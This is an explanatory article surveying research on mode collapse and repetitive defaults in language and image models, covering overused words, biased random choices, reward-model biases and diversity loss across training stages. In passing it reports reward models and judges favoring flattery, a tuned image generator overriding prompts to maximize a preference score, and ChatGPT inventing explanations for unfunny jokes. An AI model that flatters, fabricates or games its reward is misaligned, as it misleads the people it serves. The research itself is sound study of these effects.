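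The researchers compared FTPO with DPO on Gemma 3 12B, using the same pairs for both. GPT-5 scored the writing out of 100. The diversity score measures variety of wording, with the original model's score set to 100.

| Training | Listed phrases | Phrases removed | Writing quality | Diversity of wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | – | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
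| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

Banning the first tokens of 8,000 phrases was worse than either method, with a quality score of 28. FTPO worked less well on Llama 3.3 70B. The researchers had to restrict the training to prevent damage, and they removed only 66 percent of the listed phrases.

All these methods depend on a list, and removing the listed phrases doesn't guarantee variety. When Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned models' favorite character names, for example, the models began to overuse other names.

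### "Delve" and its successors in scientific papers

Researchers can also look for words that models overuse in published text. They can't control the prompts this way, but they can see how far the defaults have spread. In *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary*, Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues (2025) adapted a method from studies of excess deaths during the COVID-19 pandemic. They applied it to 15.1 million English abstracts from 2010 to 2024 in the biomedical database PubMed.

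For each word, they drew a straight line through the shares of abstracts that contained it in 2021 and 2022, then extended the line to 2024. If a word appeared in 0.10 percent of abstracts in 2021 and 0.12 percent in 2022, the expected share for 2024 would be 0.16 percent. They left out 2023 because ChatGPT could already have affected it. With p as the actual share and q as the expected one, they computed a gap and a ratio:

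δ = p − q  r = p / q

The ratio picks out rare words, such as "delves" (28 times the expected share), "underscores" (13.8 times) and "showcasing" (10.7 times), while the gap picks out common ones. The share of abstracts containing "potential" was 5.2 percentage points higher than expected, compared with 4.1 points for "findings" and 3.7 for "crucial".

In 2024, 454 words exceeded the researchers' thresholds for excess use, compared with 190 in 2021, the peak of the pandemic's influence. Nearly all the pandemic words were about the subject, such as "remdesivir". A new research topic is unlikely to explain the 2024 words, because nearly all of them were stylistic, and two thirds of the stylistic words were verbs.

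Kobak and colleagues then estimated how many abstracts had gone through a language model. If 5.2 percentage points more abstracts than expected contain "potential", and models caused the whole increase, then models must have processed at least 5.2 percent of all abstracts. Groups of words gave a higher minimum, with 13.6 percent for a set of 291 rare style words and 13.4 percent for a separate set of 10 common ones, for an average of 13.5 percent. The estimate was about 5 percent for the United Kingdom and 20 percent for China. But native English speakers may be better at noticing and deleting a model's favorite words, so the difference in actual use could be smaller.

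The calculation depends on the assumption that models caused the increase. *An LLM-Associated Register Shift in Korean Journal Abstracts* (2026) names three other possibilities: a coincidental change in academic style, new instructions from journals, and authors imitating what they read. Imitation matters most here, because a person who picks up "underscore" from other people's papers adds to the excess without using a model. Kobak and colleagues expect this effect to be small and slow, but their method can't measure it.

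Later estimates are higher. *Have Large Language Models Enhanced the Way Civil & Environmental Engineers Write?* (2026) applied a similar method to civil and environmental engineering abstracts and estimated 15.3 percent for 2024 and 26.9 percent for 2025.

The favorite words have meanwhile changed. Thelwall and Kousha (2026), in *Have LLM-associated terms increased in article full texts in all fields?*, searched 1.25 million articles from the publisher MDPI for 80 words and phrases. These are the shares of articles that contained some of them at least once:

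| Word | 2021 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| enhance | 28.1% | 37.1% | 52.1% | 65.3% |
| robust | 16.7% | 19.3% | 28.6% | 41.8% |
| underscores | 0.8% | 3.8% | 15.6% | 22.8% |
| intricate | 1.7% | 6.2% | 13.5% | 10.7% |
| delve | 0.5% | 2.3% | 4.9% | 2.1% |
| thus | 58.6% | 57.2% | 56.5% | 52.8% |

Between 2024 and 2025, 30 of the 80 terms became less common. Authors may have learned to delete "delve" after it became a notorious sign of ChatGPT, but the models changed too. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had models released from 2022 to 2025 rewrite 2,000 abstracts that predate ChatGPT and suggest titles for them. The newer models had mostly stopped using "delve" and "intricate". Some favored "via" and "beyond" in titles, and in 2025 both words began to appear in the titles of papers on the preprint server arXiv more often than their earlier trends predicted.

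Even so, only a small part of the vocabulary has changed. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) tracked 14,484 common English words in 2.5 million full papers. After 2022, 796 words surged, 71 rose and then fell, and 199 declined, including plain words such as "good" and "happen". Vocabulary changed most in computer science and least in mathematics. The trend in word variety within a paper, measured over stretches of 50 words, did not change significantly in any of the five disciplines.

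### Favorites in random choices

When a model is asked to choose at random, no option is better than another in style or quality. *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces RandomBench, a benchmark of 200 such requests. Half are text, such as coin tosses or choices between equivalent symbols, and half involve images. The researchers told seven models that accept both text and images to choose at random, with written reasoning switched off, and ran every request 50 times at a temperature of 1.

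Their randomness index is the entropy of the choices divided by its maximum. For K options chosen with frequencies P(k),

index = −Σ P(k) ln P(k) / ln K

It is 1 for perfectly even choices and 0 if the model always picks the same option. With four options, frequencies of 70, 10, 10 and 10 percent give 0.68, and frequencies of 97, 1, 1 and 1 percent give 0.12. A fair four-way choice would average about 0.98 over 50 draws, so chance can't explain these results:

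| Model | Text, English | Text, Chinese | Images, English | Images, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 Fast | 0.78 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.78 | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.23 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| Doubao Seed 1.6 | 0.61 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| GPT 5.1 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.29 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.47 |

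No model chose evenly, and in some tests a single option received up to 97 percent of the choices, when an even split would have given it 25 percent. The models consistently favored certain numbers and colors, and in the image tests they also favored options that stood out visually.

Zheng and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from the models rather than the wording, because it persists in both languages. But its strength varies a great deal. Kimi K2.5 came fairly close to random in English and hardly varied its choices in Chinese, so the language of the request evidently matters. Because the test excluded written reasoning, it doesn't show how these models would do if they could work through a method for choosing or run a random number generator.

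### Answering the original riddle

A textual override is easier to identify in a riddle than in a random choice, where no single answer is wrong. In one well-known riddle, a boy and his father are in a car crash and the father dies. At the hospital, the surgeon says, "I can't operate on him. He's my son." The surgeon is the boy's mother.

In a modified version of the riddle, the father survives and is explicitly identified as the surgeon. The question "Who is the surgeon?" is now trivial, but most of the wording is unchanged, and in the training data that wording nearly always leads to the answer "his mother". If the familiar wording makes "mother" 500 times as likely as "father" (an invented number), the new statement has to favor "father" by more than 500 to 1, or the model will answer the original riddle instead. The same arithmetic applies to a watch at 2:35. Written reasoning should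 help, because a model that first restates the facts has the words "the surgeon is the father" right before its answer.

Jentzsch and Kersting ran a similar test with jokes. They took the 25 jokes ChatGPT told most often, removed the wordplay, for example by replacing the word with the double meaning, and asked ChatGPT to classify the resulting sentences. It sometimes classified a sentence as a joke because of familiar features, such as the question-and-answer form, even with nothing funny left in it. ChatGPT also made up explanations of why failed jokes were funny. These results apply to ChatGPT as it was in early 2023, not to current models.

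ChatGPT also mixed up known jokes. In one, a man puts his watch in a blender to make time fly, and in another, a man puts his money in the freezer because he wants cold hard cash. ChatGPT twice produced a man who puts his money in the blender to make time fly, which makes no sense. When the researchers asked for a joke about machine learning, ChatGPT kept the form of the chicken joke and had an algorithm cross the road to reach the other side of the training data.

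Hamilton found a similar failure in stories. Each prompt described an author by features such as education, gender and ethnicity, but gpt-3.5-turbo's recurring names and plots stayed much the same across authors.

### Web text or later training?

Some of this material clearly came from the web, since ChatGPT's 25 jokes were all online. But that doesn't explain why a model tells the same joke a hundred times in a thousand tries.

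The best attempt to trace a textual default to its source is Hamilton and Mimno's. The training data of OLMo 3 is public, so they could compare how often the favorite words appear in generated stories and in several kinds of human and training text. These are rates per million words:

| Word | Generated stories | Published novels | Fiction in the web data | Stories in the post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
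| Elias | 2,428 | 2.7 | 4.0 | 52.7 |
| Elara | 1,221 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 108 |
| lighthouse | 3,005 | 5.5 | 4.6 | 10.1 |
| clockmaker | 108 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 1.4 |

The frequency of these names in web fiction can't by itself explain why models use them so often. Elara is 90 times as common in the post-training stories as in web fiction, which suggests that later training plays a role. But the generated stories contain Elara 11 times as often as the post-training stories do, and Elias 46 times as often. Only 3,053 of the 78,958 post-training stories, about 4 percent, include any of the 11 favorite words.

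Part of the difference may come from the requests. Many of the post-training stories are fan fiction about existing characters, so they don't call for a new character named Elias. As with shop photographs of watches, the relevant share is among similar cases, here stories that answer an open request, and it could be well above 4 percent. Hamilton and Mimno also suggest, but didn't test, that later training may steer the model away from copyrighted characters and adult content, leaving the harmless lighthouse stories as the safest choice.

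The favorite words are more common in the data for later training stages. They appear in 3 percent of the stories for supervised fine-tuning, 8 percent for DPO and 11 percent for reinforcement learning. For DPO, however, the researchers counted only the preferred answers. If Elias were just as common in the rejected answers, training on these pairs would do little to make the name more likely.

Comparing a model before and after tuning is more direct. Janus compared davinci with its tuned relative, and Karouzos and colleagues measured Olmo 3. Both found that answers differed less in meaning after tuning. This supports the view that later training turns a mild preference into a strong default, but neither study counted particular jokes or names. Hamilton's study can't settle the question because its three OpenAI models had all already gone through some tuning, and RandomBench can't because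 it doesn't include a base model.

The evidence linking the vocabulary of scientific papers to later training is only circumstantial. Models went from using "delve" often to using it rarely within a few releases. The body of older web text can't have changed that quickly, so later training is the more likely cause, although developers also change their pretraining data between releases. A decisive test would be to give the same open-ended requests to a base model and to the versions saved after each later training stage, then count the same words, names and jokes in each.

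## How training on human preferences narrows outputs

If the people who compare outputs for preference tuning slightly favor one kind of answer, training can make it a strong default. Zhang and colleagues argue that people prefer familiar text, which they call typicality bias, and that this is a major reason tuned language models repeat themselves. They cite psychological findings that people come to like what they encounter often, and that they find text truer and better when it is easy to process.

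### From a slight preference to a strong default

The derivation starts with the reward that the reward model gives to an answer y to a prompt x:

r = r_true(x, y) + ε(x) + α log π_ref(y | x)

Here r_true is how good the answer really is, and π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the base model would give it. That probability is a proxy for familiarity, because a base model learns to assign high probabilities to the kind of text people write. The weight α measures how much raters favor familiar answers. The noise term ε is the same for every answer to a given prompt.

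RLHF then looks for the model π that maximizes

average reward − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The KL divergence penalizes the tuned model for departing from the reference model π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty. To find the best π, one can rewrite this objective as

β log Z − β KL(π ‖ π\*), where π\* = π_ref exp(r/β) / Z

and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities in π\* add up to one. Only the second term depends on π. A KL divergence is never negative and equals zero only when the two distributions are identical, so the best possible model is π\* itself.

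The last step is to put the reward into π\*. The factor exp(r/β) splits into exp(r_true/β), π_ref^(α/β) and exp(ε/β). The noise factor is the same for every answer, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled. The power of π_ref combines with the π_ref already in the formula, which gives

π\*(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x)^γ × exp(r_true(x, y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

When one answer is much better than the others, the second factor determines which one the model favors. When several answers are equally good, that factor is the same for all of them, so only π_ref^γ distinguishes them. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, so the bias breaks the tie in favor of the answers the base model already gave most often. This is equivalent to lowering the temperature to 1/γ, except that it applies to whole answers rather than single tokens.

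Suppose the base model produces two equally good jokes, one 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7. The odds of the first joke over the second rise from 1.5 to 1 to about 15 to 1, a split of 94 to 6. For the two to be equally likely, the second joke's true reward would have to be about 0.27 higher than the first's. Without typicality bias, a lead of 0.04 would be enough.

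These numbers are illustrative. Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole answer. If a joke has 20 tokens and α applies to the average, γ is only about 1.3 and the split is 63 to 37. The value of α also depends on the scale of the rewards, which differs between training runs, and the β here is just an example. Developers usually start RLHF from a supervised fine-tuned model, so the penalty often uses that model as its reference instead of the base model that stands in for familiarity.

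### Do raters reward familiarity or quality?

To test for typicality bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which each answer has separate ratings for correctness and overall helpfulness. They took 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings and fitted

P(first answer rated more helpful) = σ(α × difference in average log-probability per token)

where σ is the logistic function. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with probabilities from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 with those from GLM 4.5. In practical terms, if an answer went from one standard deviation less typical than its rival to one standard deviation more typical, its chance of winning rose by 17 to 19 percentage points. Using all 28,283 pairs and adjusting for correctness gave slightly lower estimates of 0.46 and 0.49.

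In a broader check of five base models on four preference datasets, the models gave the preferred answer a higher probability than the rejected one in 52 to 62 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. Agreement was weakest, at 52 to 56 percent, on a set of summaries compared by people. GPT-4 labeled one of the other datasets, so the result on that dataset provides little evidence about human taste.

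Two equally correct answers can still differ in quality, because one may be clumsy or drift off the subject. A base model would probably assign that answer a lower likelihood, and a rater would find it less helpful even if the rater didn't care about familiarity. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) reviews earlier research showing that the quality of generated text falls at both ends of the likelihood range. At the unlikely end, likelihood therefore partly measures coherence. The HelpSteer result establishes that raters favor likely text among equally correct answers, but it doesn't separate the effect of familiarity from the effect of qualities that nobody rated.

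The distinction matters little for the narrowing itself, because γ is greater than 1 whatever makes the reward rise with the base model's probability. It matters more for choosing a remedy, because removing a preference for clear writing would make the answers worse.

Nik Khah and Bahreini also tested whether tuning makes a model prefer predictable writing. They had several versions of two open model families, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, write short stories and judge pairs of stories by the other family. The tuned models wrote more predictable stories than the untuned ones. Surprise per token, measured with a base model from the other family, was 7 to 9 percent lower for OLMo-2 and 24 to 25 percent lower for Zephyr. But when asked which story was better, the tuned judges chose the more predictable one hardly more often than their base models did. The estimated increase was under one percentage point,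 although the data don't rule out an increase of about five points on the pairs that differed most.

This result doesn't refute typicality bias, since a model may write one way and judge another. A bigger problem for the theory is that nearly all of the drop in surprise came during supervised fine-tuning, before the models had trained on any comparisons, so typicality bias in those comparisons can't explain it.

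### Why small differences in reward become large

Even if raters had no taste for the familiar, preference tuning could still produce strong defaults. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, start from the same formula for the best possible model and compare two answers. The unknown Z cancels, leaving

π\*(y₁) / π\*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁) / π_ref(y₂)] × exp([r(y₁) − r(y₂)] / β)

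The difference in reward sits inside an exponential and is divided by β, which is often small. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model and one scores 0.1 higher, the result depends on β as follows:

| β | How many times likelier the higher-scoring answer becomes |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7 |
| 0.01 | about 22,000 |
| 0.001 | about 10^43 |

GX-Chen and colleagues describe 0.001 as a commonly used value for β. A reward model that outputs decimal numbers will almost never give two jokes the same score. With such a small β, nearly all the probability therefore goes to whichever joke scores slightly higher. The model would then repeat itself even if training worked perfectly, because a narrow distribution maximizes the objective.

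Exact ties do occur when software checks the answers, as in mathematics, where every correct solution may earn a reward of 1. The exponential then equals 1, so the ratio of two correct answers' probabilities stays as it was in the reference model for any β. Training then neither narrows the choice among correct answers nor makes the rare ones relatively more common.

The theory of typicality bias is a special case of this account. If the rewards were exactly equal, the two jokes in the example would stay at 60 and 40 percent. Typicality bias adds a small bonus for the more familiar joke, and a low β enlarges its effect. A quirk of the reward model could just as well favor the other joke, and the tuned model would then have a different default from the base model.

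GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to output either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the ordinary runs, the model ended up giving only one of the numbers. Most runs settled on 1, which the model had favored at the start. Equal rewards should have left that preference unchanged, so the formula for the optimum can't explain any runs that settled on 2. Something in the training process must also contribute.

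A more realistic test produced a much smaller effect. The researchers tuned Qwen3-1.7B on ordinary user requests with a learned reward model, then measured its answers to creative questions. With two standard algorithms, semantic diversity fell from 0.220 to about 0.19, while variety of wording rose from 0.41 to about 0.50. The average number of clearly different answers hardly changed. Actual training usually stops well before the theoretical optimum, so the very large ratios in the table aren't predictions of what a user will see.

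Researchers disagree about which part of the training objective narrows outputs. Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, blame the direction of the KL divergence. Reinforcement learning implicitly minimizes the "reverse" form, which lets a model concentrate on some likely regions of the target distribution and neglect others. GX-Chen and colleagues reply that this happens when a model is too simple to match the whole target. A flexible model could match a target with many peaks using either form, so they think the main problem is that the target usually has only one peak.

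### A possible answer can still be a very rare one

With a KL penalty, the optimal model gives some probability to every answer the reference model might give, because it multiplies the reference model's probability by an exponential, which is never zero. This might seem to rule out mode collapse. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, use this argument to conclude that the penalty prevents mode collapse in their system, which trains one model to produce flawed reasoning steps and another to catch them.

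The argument is valid if collapse means that some outputs have become impossible. But variety depends on how the probability is divided among the outputs. In the joke example, the second joke remains possible at 6 percent, but the effective number of jokes, measured by the Vendi score, falls from 1.96 to 1.26. An answer 10^43 times less likely than its rival is also still possible, but no user will ever see it.

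A larger β keeps the tuned model closer to the reference model and so preserves more of its variety, but bad answers also keep more of their original probability. Another common safeguard is an entropy bonus, which rewards a model for spreading its probability more evenly. According to GX-Chen and colleagues' 2026 web summary of their paper, the bonus has the same weakness, because small differences in reward still turn into exponential differences in probability.

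The penalty in real software may also differ from the one in the formula. *A Comedy of Estimators* (Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues, 2025) examined how programs estimate the KL divergence from samples. The method popularized by GRPO (group relative policy optimization, an algorithm that samples several answers to a prompt and compares their rewards) pushes the model in a systematically wrong direction, so it doesn't optimize the intended objective. Another variant's push averages exactly zero, so it has no overall effect as a penalty. A trained model may therefore differ from the one the formula describes.

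### A head start that grows

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, look at the training process rather than its endpoint. They study a simple model that has one adjustable score for each possible outcome and converts the scores into probabilities. Training raises the average reward by following its slope. If p_i is the probability of outcome i, and its advantage a_i is its reward minus the current average reward, the score of outcome i changes at the rate p_i × a_i. For two outcomes i and j, this means

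rate of change of log(p_i / p_j) = p_i a_i − p_j a_j

Each outcome's advantage is multiplied by its probability, so when two outcomes are equally good, the more common one gets a larger update. Suppose a model tells two equally good jokes with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3 and a bad one with a probability of 0.2. The good jokes earn a reward of 1 and the bad one earns 0, so the average is 0.8. Both good jokes have an advantage of 0.2, but their scores rise at rates of 0.10 and 0.06. The first joke pulls ahead only because the model tells it, and so reinforces it, more often. *Mode collapse in RL may be fueled by the update equation*, a forum post from 2023, had already suggested that the update rule contributes to collapse.

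This could explain why a model that earns the same reward for 1 and 2 settles on one of them. It could also explain why the model sometimes settles on the less likely number, since chance early in training can put either one ahead. Sinha and colleagues saw a similar result on a small grid with four equally good regions, where GRPO put most of the probability on one region even though training included an entropy bonus to encourage exploration.

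Their claim that collapse is inevitable is too strong for some cases. If every outcome earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and nothing changes. In the joke example, the drift slows as the bad joke disappears, because the average reward approaches 1 and the advantage of the good jokes approaches zero. A KL penalty also pulls the two good jokes back toward their original ratio. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge this pull but regard it as needing careful tuning, and it is weak when β is very small.

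### Lists, jargon and flattery

Reward models have biases besides any preference for familiar text. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested for biases toward length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. For each feature, they had a language model rewrite answers to exaggerate it, then rewrite the results to remove it. Since both versions were rewrites, they ideally differed only in that feature. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature, and the researchers compared the majority verdicts with those of four open reward models and three commercial language models acting as judges.

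The models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4 percent of cases. For vagueness and jargon, the reward models' choices differed from people's more than half the time. The commercial judges chose the flattering answer in roughly 75 to 85 percent of pairs, while people chose it in about 50 percent. The models chose lists in 89.5 percent of pairs, but people mostly liked the lists too, so the reward models' choices differed from theirs only about 15 percent of the time.

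The training data is part of the cause. Bharadwaj and colleagues looked at 2,500 comparisons from the dataset behind the four reward models. When only one of two answers contained a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5 percent of the time. For jargon, the figure was 54.4 percent. A reward model can learn such a pattern as a shortcut and apply it where people wouldn't. In the rewritten pairs, the five features had an average correlation of +0.36 with the reward models' choices and −0.12 with people's. Further training on examples that penalized the exaggerated features reduced disagreement with people from 39.4 to 32.5 percent.

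The formula for the optimum shows how such a bias could narrow a language model's answers. When β is 0.1, a reward bonus of 0.2 for lists multiplies the odds of a list over equally good prose by exp(0.2/0.1), or about 7. Unlike typicality bias, which strengthens what was already common, a bonus for lists or jargon can create a default that the base model didn't have. Bharadwaj and colleagues didn't train a language model with these rewards and measure its variety, so the narrowing remains an inference.

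When language models judged stories in Nik Khah and Bahreini's experiment, the tuned models were more influenced than their base models by a story's length and by which story came first. Asked which text was "more creative", one tuned model chose a story with its words scrambled over the original 87 percent of the time. All the judges could still tell the two apart when asked which was "better".

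### Where the "AI look" comes from

Developers tune image generators in much the same way, with a preference model that scores pictures. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) notes that most of the openly available models on LMArena, a public leaderboard based on users' votes, have had some form of preference tuning.

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect on the open generator FLUX.1-dev. They used several methods to tune it to score well on HPS-v2.1, a version of CLIP trained on people's rankings of pictures. Then they gave each model 3,200 prompts that asked for different kinds of people, art styles, layouts, and lighting or color. A higher number means more variety in every column except faces,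 where a lower number means more variety.

| Model | HPS-v2.1 score | Faces (lower is better) | Art styles | Layouts | Light and color |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev before this tuning | 0.310 | 0.280 | 0.179 | 0.563 | 0.408 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.361 | 0.348 | 0.130 | 0.488 | 0.259 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.367 | 0.391 | 0.044 | 0.389 | 0.168 |
| Flow-GRPO, with CLIP as a second reward | 0.343 | 0.276 | 0.133 | 0.506 | 0.316 |
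| SRPO | 0.296 | 0.259 | 0.234 | 0.580 | 0.352 |

Flow-GRPO achieved the highest preference score and lost the most variety, with its coverage of art styles falling by three quarters. Because the prompts specified the variations, the tuned models were overriding instructions, not just filling in unspecified details with less variety. They drew nearly identical faces for prompts that described different people, and kept their usual bright look when prompts called for dark or black-and-white pictures. Flow-GRPO's score on GenEval, which tests objects, colors, counts and positions, also fell from 0.66 to 0.52.

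Preference tuning doesn't always do this much damage. Adding a second reward for matching the prompt prevented much of the loss seen with Flow-GRPO, and SRPO, another tuning method, increased the variety of faces, styles and layouts. The outcome evidently depends on what the reward measures and how strongly training optimizes for it.

The preference model HPS-v2.1 also helps explain the smooth, glossy style that many people recognize as the "AI look". Chen, Hu and colleagues report that it scores such pictures higher than people would. In one of their examples, the generator responded to a prompt for a minimalist picture with an oily, overworked one, which HPS-v2.1 scored highly but a human judge did not. When the researchers added "realistic" to the prompt they gave HPS-v2.1, the score of a glossy picture dropped. A generator trained to raise this score can therefore do so by adding gloss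 to everything.

*DiverseGRPO* (2025) reports that models produce nearly identical characters and viewpoints after this kind of tuning, and attributes this to scoring each picture separately. A picture then gets the same score whether it is the first of its kind or the hundredth. According to the paper's derivation, the tuned model at equilibrium produces only the kind of picture with the highest average reward. The paper adds that the usual penalties don't account for the early denoising steps, which matter most for variety.

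Some researchers use a learned aesthetic score as the reward instead. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) trains with LAION's aesthetic predictor, among other rewards, and warns that over-optimizing a reward often makes images unrecognizable and less varied. The reward shapes every picture the model is trained to produce, so the taste of the predictor's few raters could have even more influence than when developers use the predictor to filter a dataset.

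For faces, the bias begins with the human raters. Mannering and colleagues had 47 people rank sets of four faces. The participants believed all the faces were AI-generated, but two in each set were real photographs. Between those two, which should have been about equally realistic, people tended to rank the face they found more attractive higher, even when asked to judge only image quality. The effect was stronger when they were asked for their aesthetic preference. Faces that seemed more familiar did not rank significantly higher, so at least in this small study, attractiveness mattered more than familiarity.

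The same bias turned up in preference models. The researchers used software to alter 40 attributes of 100 faces one at a time, including hair color, age and attractiveness. For four of the five preference models, attractiveness had the strongest correlation with the score, ranging from 0.49 to 0.68. The correlation was highest for HPS-v2.1, which was used as the reward in the FLUX.1-dev experiment. This may be one reason the faces in that experiment became so similar, though Chen, Hu and colleagues didn't measure attractiveness.

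In an example from Mannering and colleagues, four preference models scored an attractive face from Stable Diffusion 1.5, a 2022 model, above an unattractive face from the much newer GPT-Image-2, even though the older model's image had visible flaws. The researchers also found that using such scores to guide generation made faces younger and more feminine, and could override a prompt that explicitly asked for an unattractive face.

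Preference tuning might strengthen the 10:10 default in the same way. If raters of generated pictures react to 10:10 as favorably as the people in Karim and colleagues' experiment did, a preference model could learn to score watches set to 10:10 slightly higher, and tuning with a weak KL penalty would amplify that preference. Nobody appears to have compared the times shown on clocks drawn by the same generator before and after preference tuning.

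## Which training stages remove diversity

In theory, preference tuning should narrow a model's outputs, but other post-training stages could narrow them too. Researchers can measure each stage's effect by comparing versions of the model saved before and after it.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues made an early comparison of this kind in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model to summarize Reddit posts, first with SFT and then with RLHF, and drew 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. After RLHF, the summaries of a given post varied much less in wording and meaning than after SFT. A larger KL penalty reduced variety even further, the opposite of what the formula for the optimal model predicts. With models tuned to follow general instructions, the researchers saw no meaningful difference between SFT and RLHF,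 though they suspected their measures didn't suit long answers. They also didn't measure the base model, so their results don't show how much variety SFT had already removed.

### Three training lines from one base model

Karouzos and colleagues included the base model. They used Olmo 3, whose developers have released the versions saved after each stage, and compared 13 versions with 7 billion parameters from three lines of training:

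- The Think line writes out its reasoning before it answers. In SFT it learned from about 2.3 million examples by two "teacher" models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. DPO and reinforcement learning followed.
- The Instruct line answers directly. It went through the same three stages, but its SFT examples came from a wider range of sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1.
- The RL-Zero line skipped SFT and DPO. Its six versions went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning.

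Each version produced 16 outputs per prompt on 15 tasks, ranging from math problems to stories. The researchers removed the written reasoning and measured the embedding distance between the final answers. These are the average changes at each stage, as percentages of the base model's variety:

| Line | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
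| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93 |

The Instruct line's SFT stage started from the Think line's SFT model rather than the base model. That model had already lost 62 percent of its diversity, and training on the new examples restored some of it. The wider range of sources may be the reason, but further training on any different data might have had a similar effect. The two lines also differ in whether their examples contain reasoning, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers.

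The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Think, SFT | Think, DPO | Instruct, SFT | Instruct, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | −56 | −6 | −49 | −9 |
| Conversations about contested values | −75 | −3 | −65 | −11 |
| Varied requests from real users | −52 | −2 | −61 | −2 |
| News summaries (CNN/DailyMail) | −70 | −8 | −20 | −53 |
| Predicting a program's output | −60 | −8 | −9 | −63 |
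| School math problems | −64 | −6 | −39 | +21 |

For the open-ended requests in the first three rows, SFT accounts for most of the loss in both lines. The Instruct line's large average loss at DPO comes mainly from other tasks, such as summarizing and predicting a program's output. For stories, SFT seems to be the main cause of the loss in Olmo 3 even with the broader data, although the Instruct line may have inherited some of that loss from the Think line.

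Two other comparisons partly agree. In *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, Fortier, Chen and West (2026) asked 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each, of two sizes each of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, another open model family. After SFT, the answers to most questions already had an average cosine similarity above 0.7, and later stages raised it only modestly. *I've Seen How This Goes* (2026) tested the older OLMo 2 and based its measure of variety on how predictable each new answer becomes once a language model has seen the previous ones. By that measure, variety fell at every stage, including DPO and reinforcement learning.

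### Why imitation can narrow a model

For a given prompt, the average loss in SFT is

loss = H(p_data) + KL(p_data ‖ π)

where p_data is the distribution of example answers, H is its entropy and π is the model. Training can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when the model reproduces the examples' distribution exactly. A perfect student is therefore exactly as varied as its teachers taken together. If a base model tells ten jokes equally often and two teachers tell one joke each, the student ends up with two jokes at most. Adding teachers helps only if they have different favorites, and the GPT models among the Instruct line's sources all come from OpenAI.

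*Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) provides some support for this account. Models' outputs were less varied the more closely the models fit their SFT data and the more examples they were trained on. Larger base models produced more varied outputs than smaller ones, but after post-training the order reversed. The reversal would make sense if larger models are better at imitating a narrow set of examples.

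SFT can also bring out a default that doesn't appear in the examples. Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 8B on 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about subjects unrelated to the test. They then asked it for 100 metaphors on each of five topics. For four of the topics, the model had a default image, such as a river for time, that it can't have learned from the 30 metaphors.

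The researchers next added one metaphor for each topic to the training data. When the metaphor used the model's most common image, that image appeared in 48 to 92 percent of the outputs. When it used a food image, such as time as a sandwich, the model didn't adopt it and still described time as a river in 48 percent of the outputs. In a follow-up test, however, five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor were enough to teach it to the model, so the researchers' conclusion that SFT can amplify a default but not introduce one is too strong. Real SFT datasets can contain millions of examples, so a teacher model's most common phrase could easily appear that often.

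Fortier and colleagues also got base models to converge on favorite metaphors through prompting alone. Some of the drop in diversity measured after SFT may therefore occur because the model now responds as an assistant, a role in which it already favored certain answers before SFT.

### Different words, similar stories

Stories from the Think line, the reasoning version of Olmo 3, became more varied in wording as they became more alike in meaning. Most of both changes happened at SFT, which brought the wording score to 0.73 and the embedding distance to 0.24. The Vendi score fell from 6.9 to 2.9, so 16 stories had about as much variety as three completely different ones.

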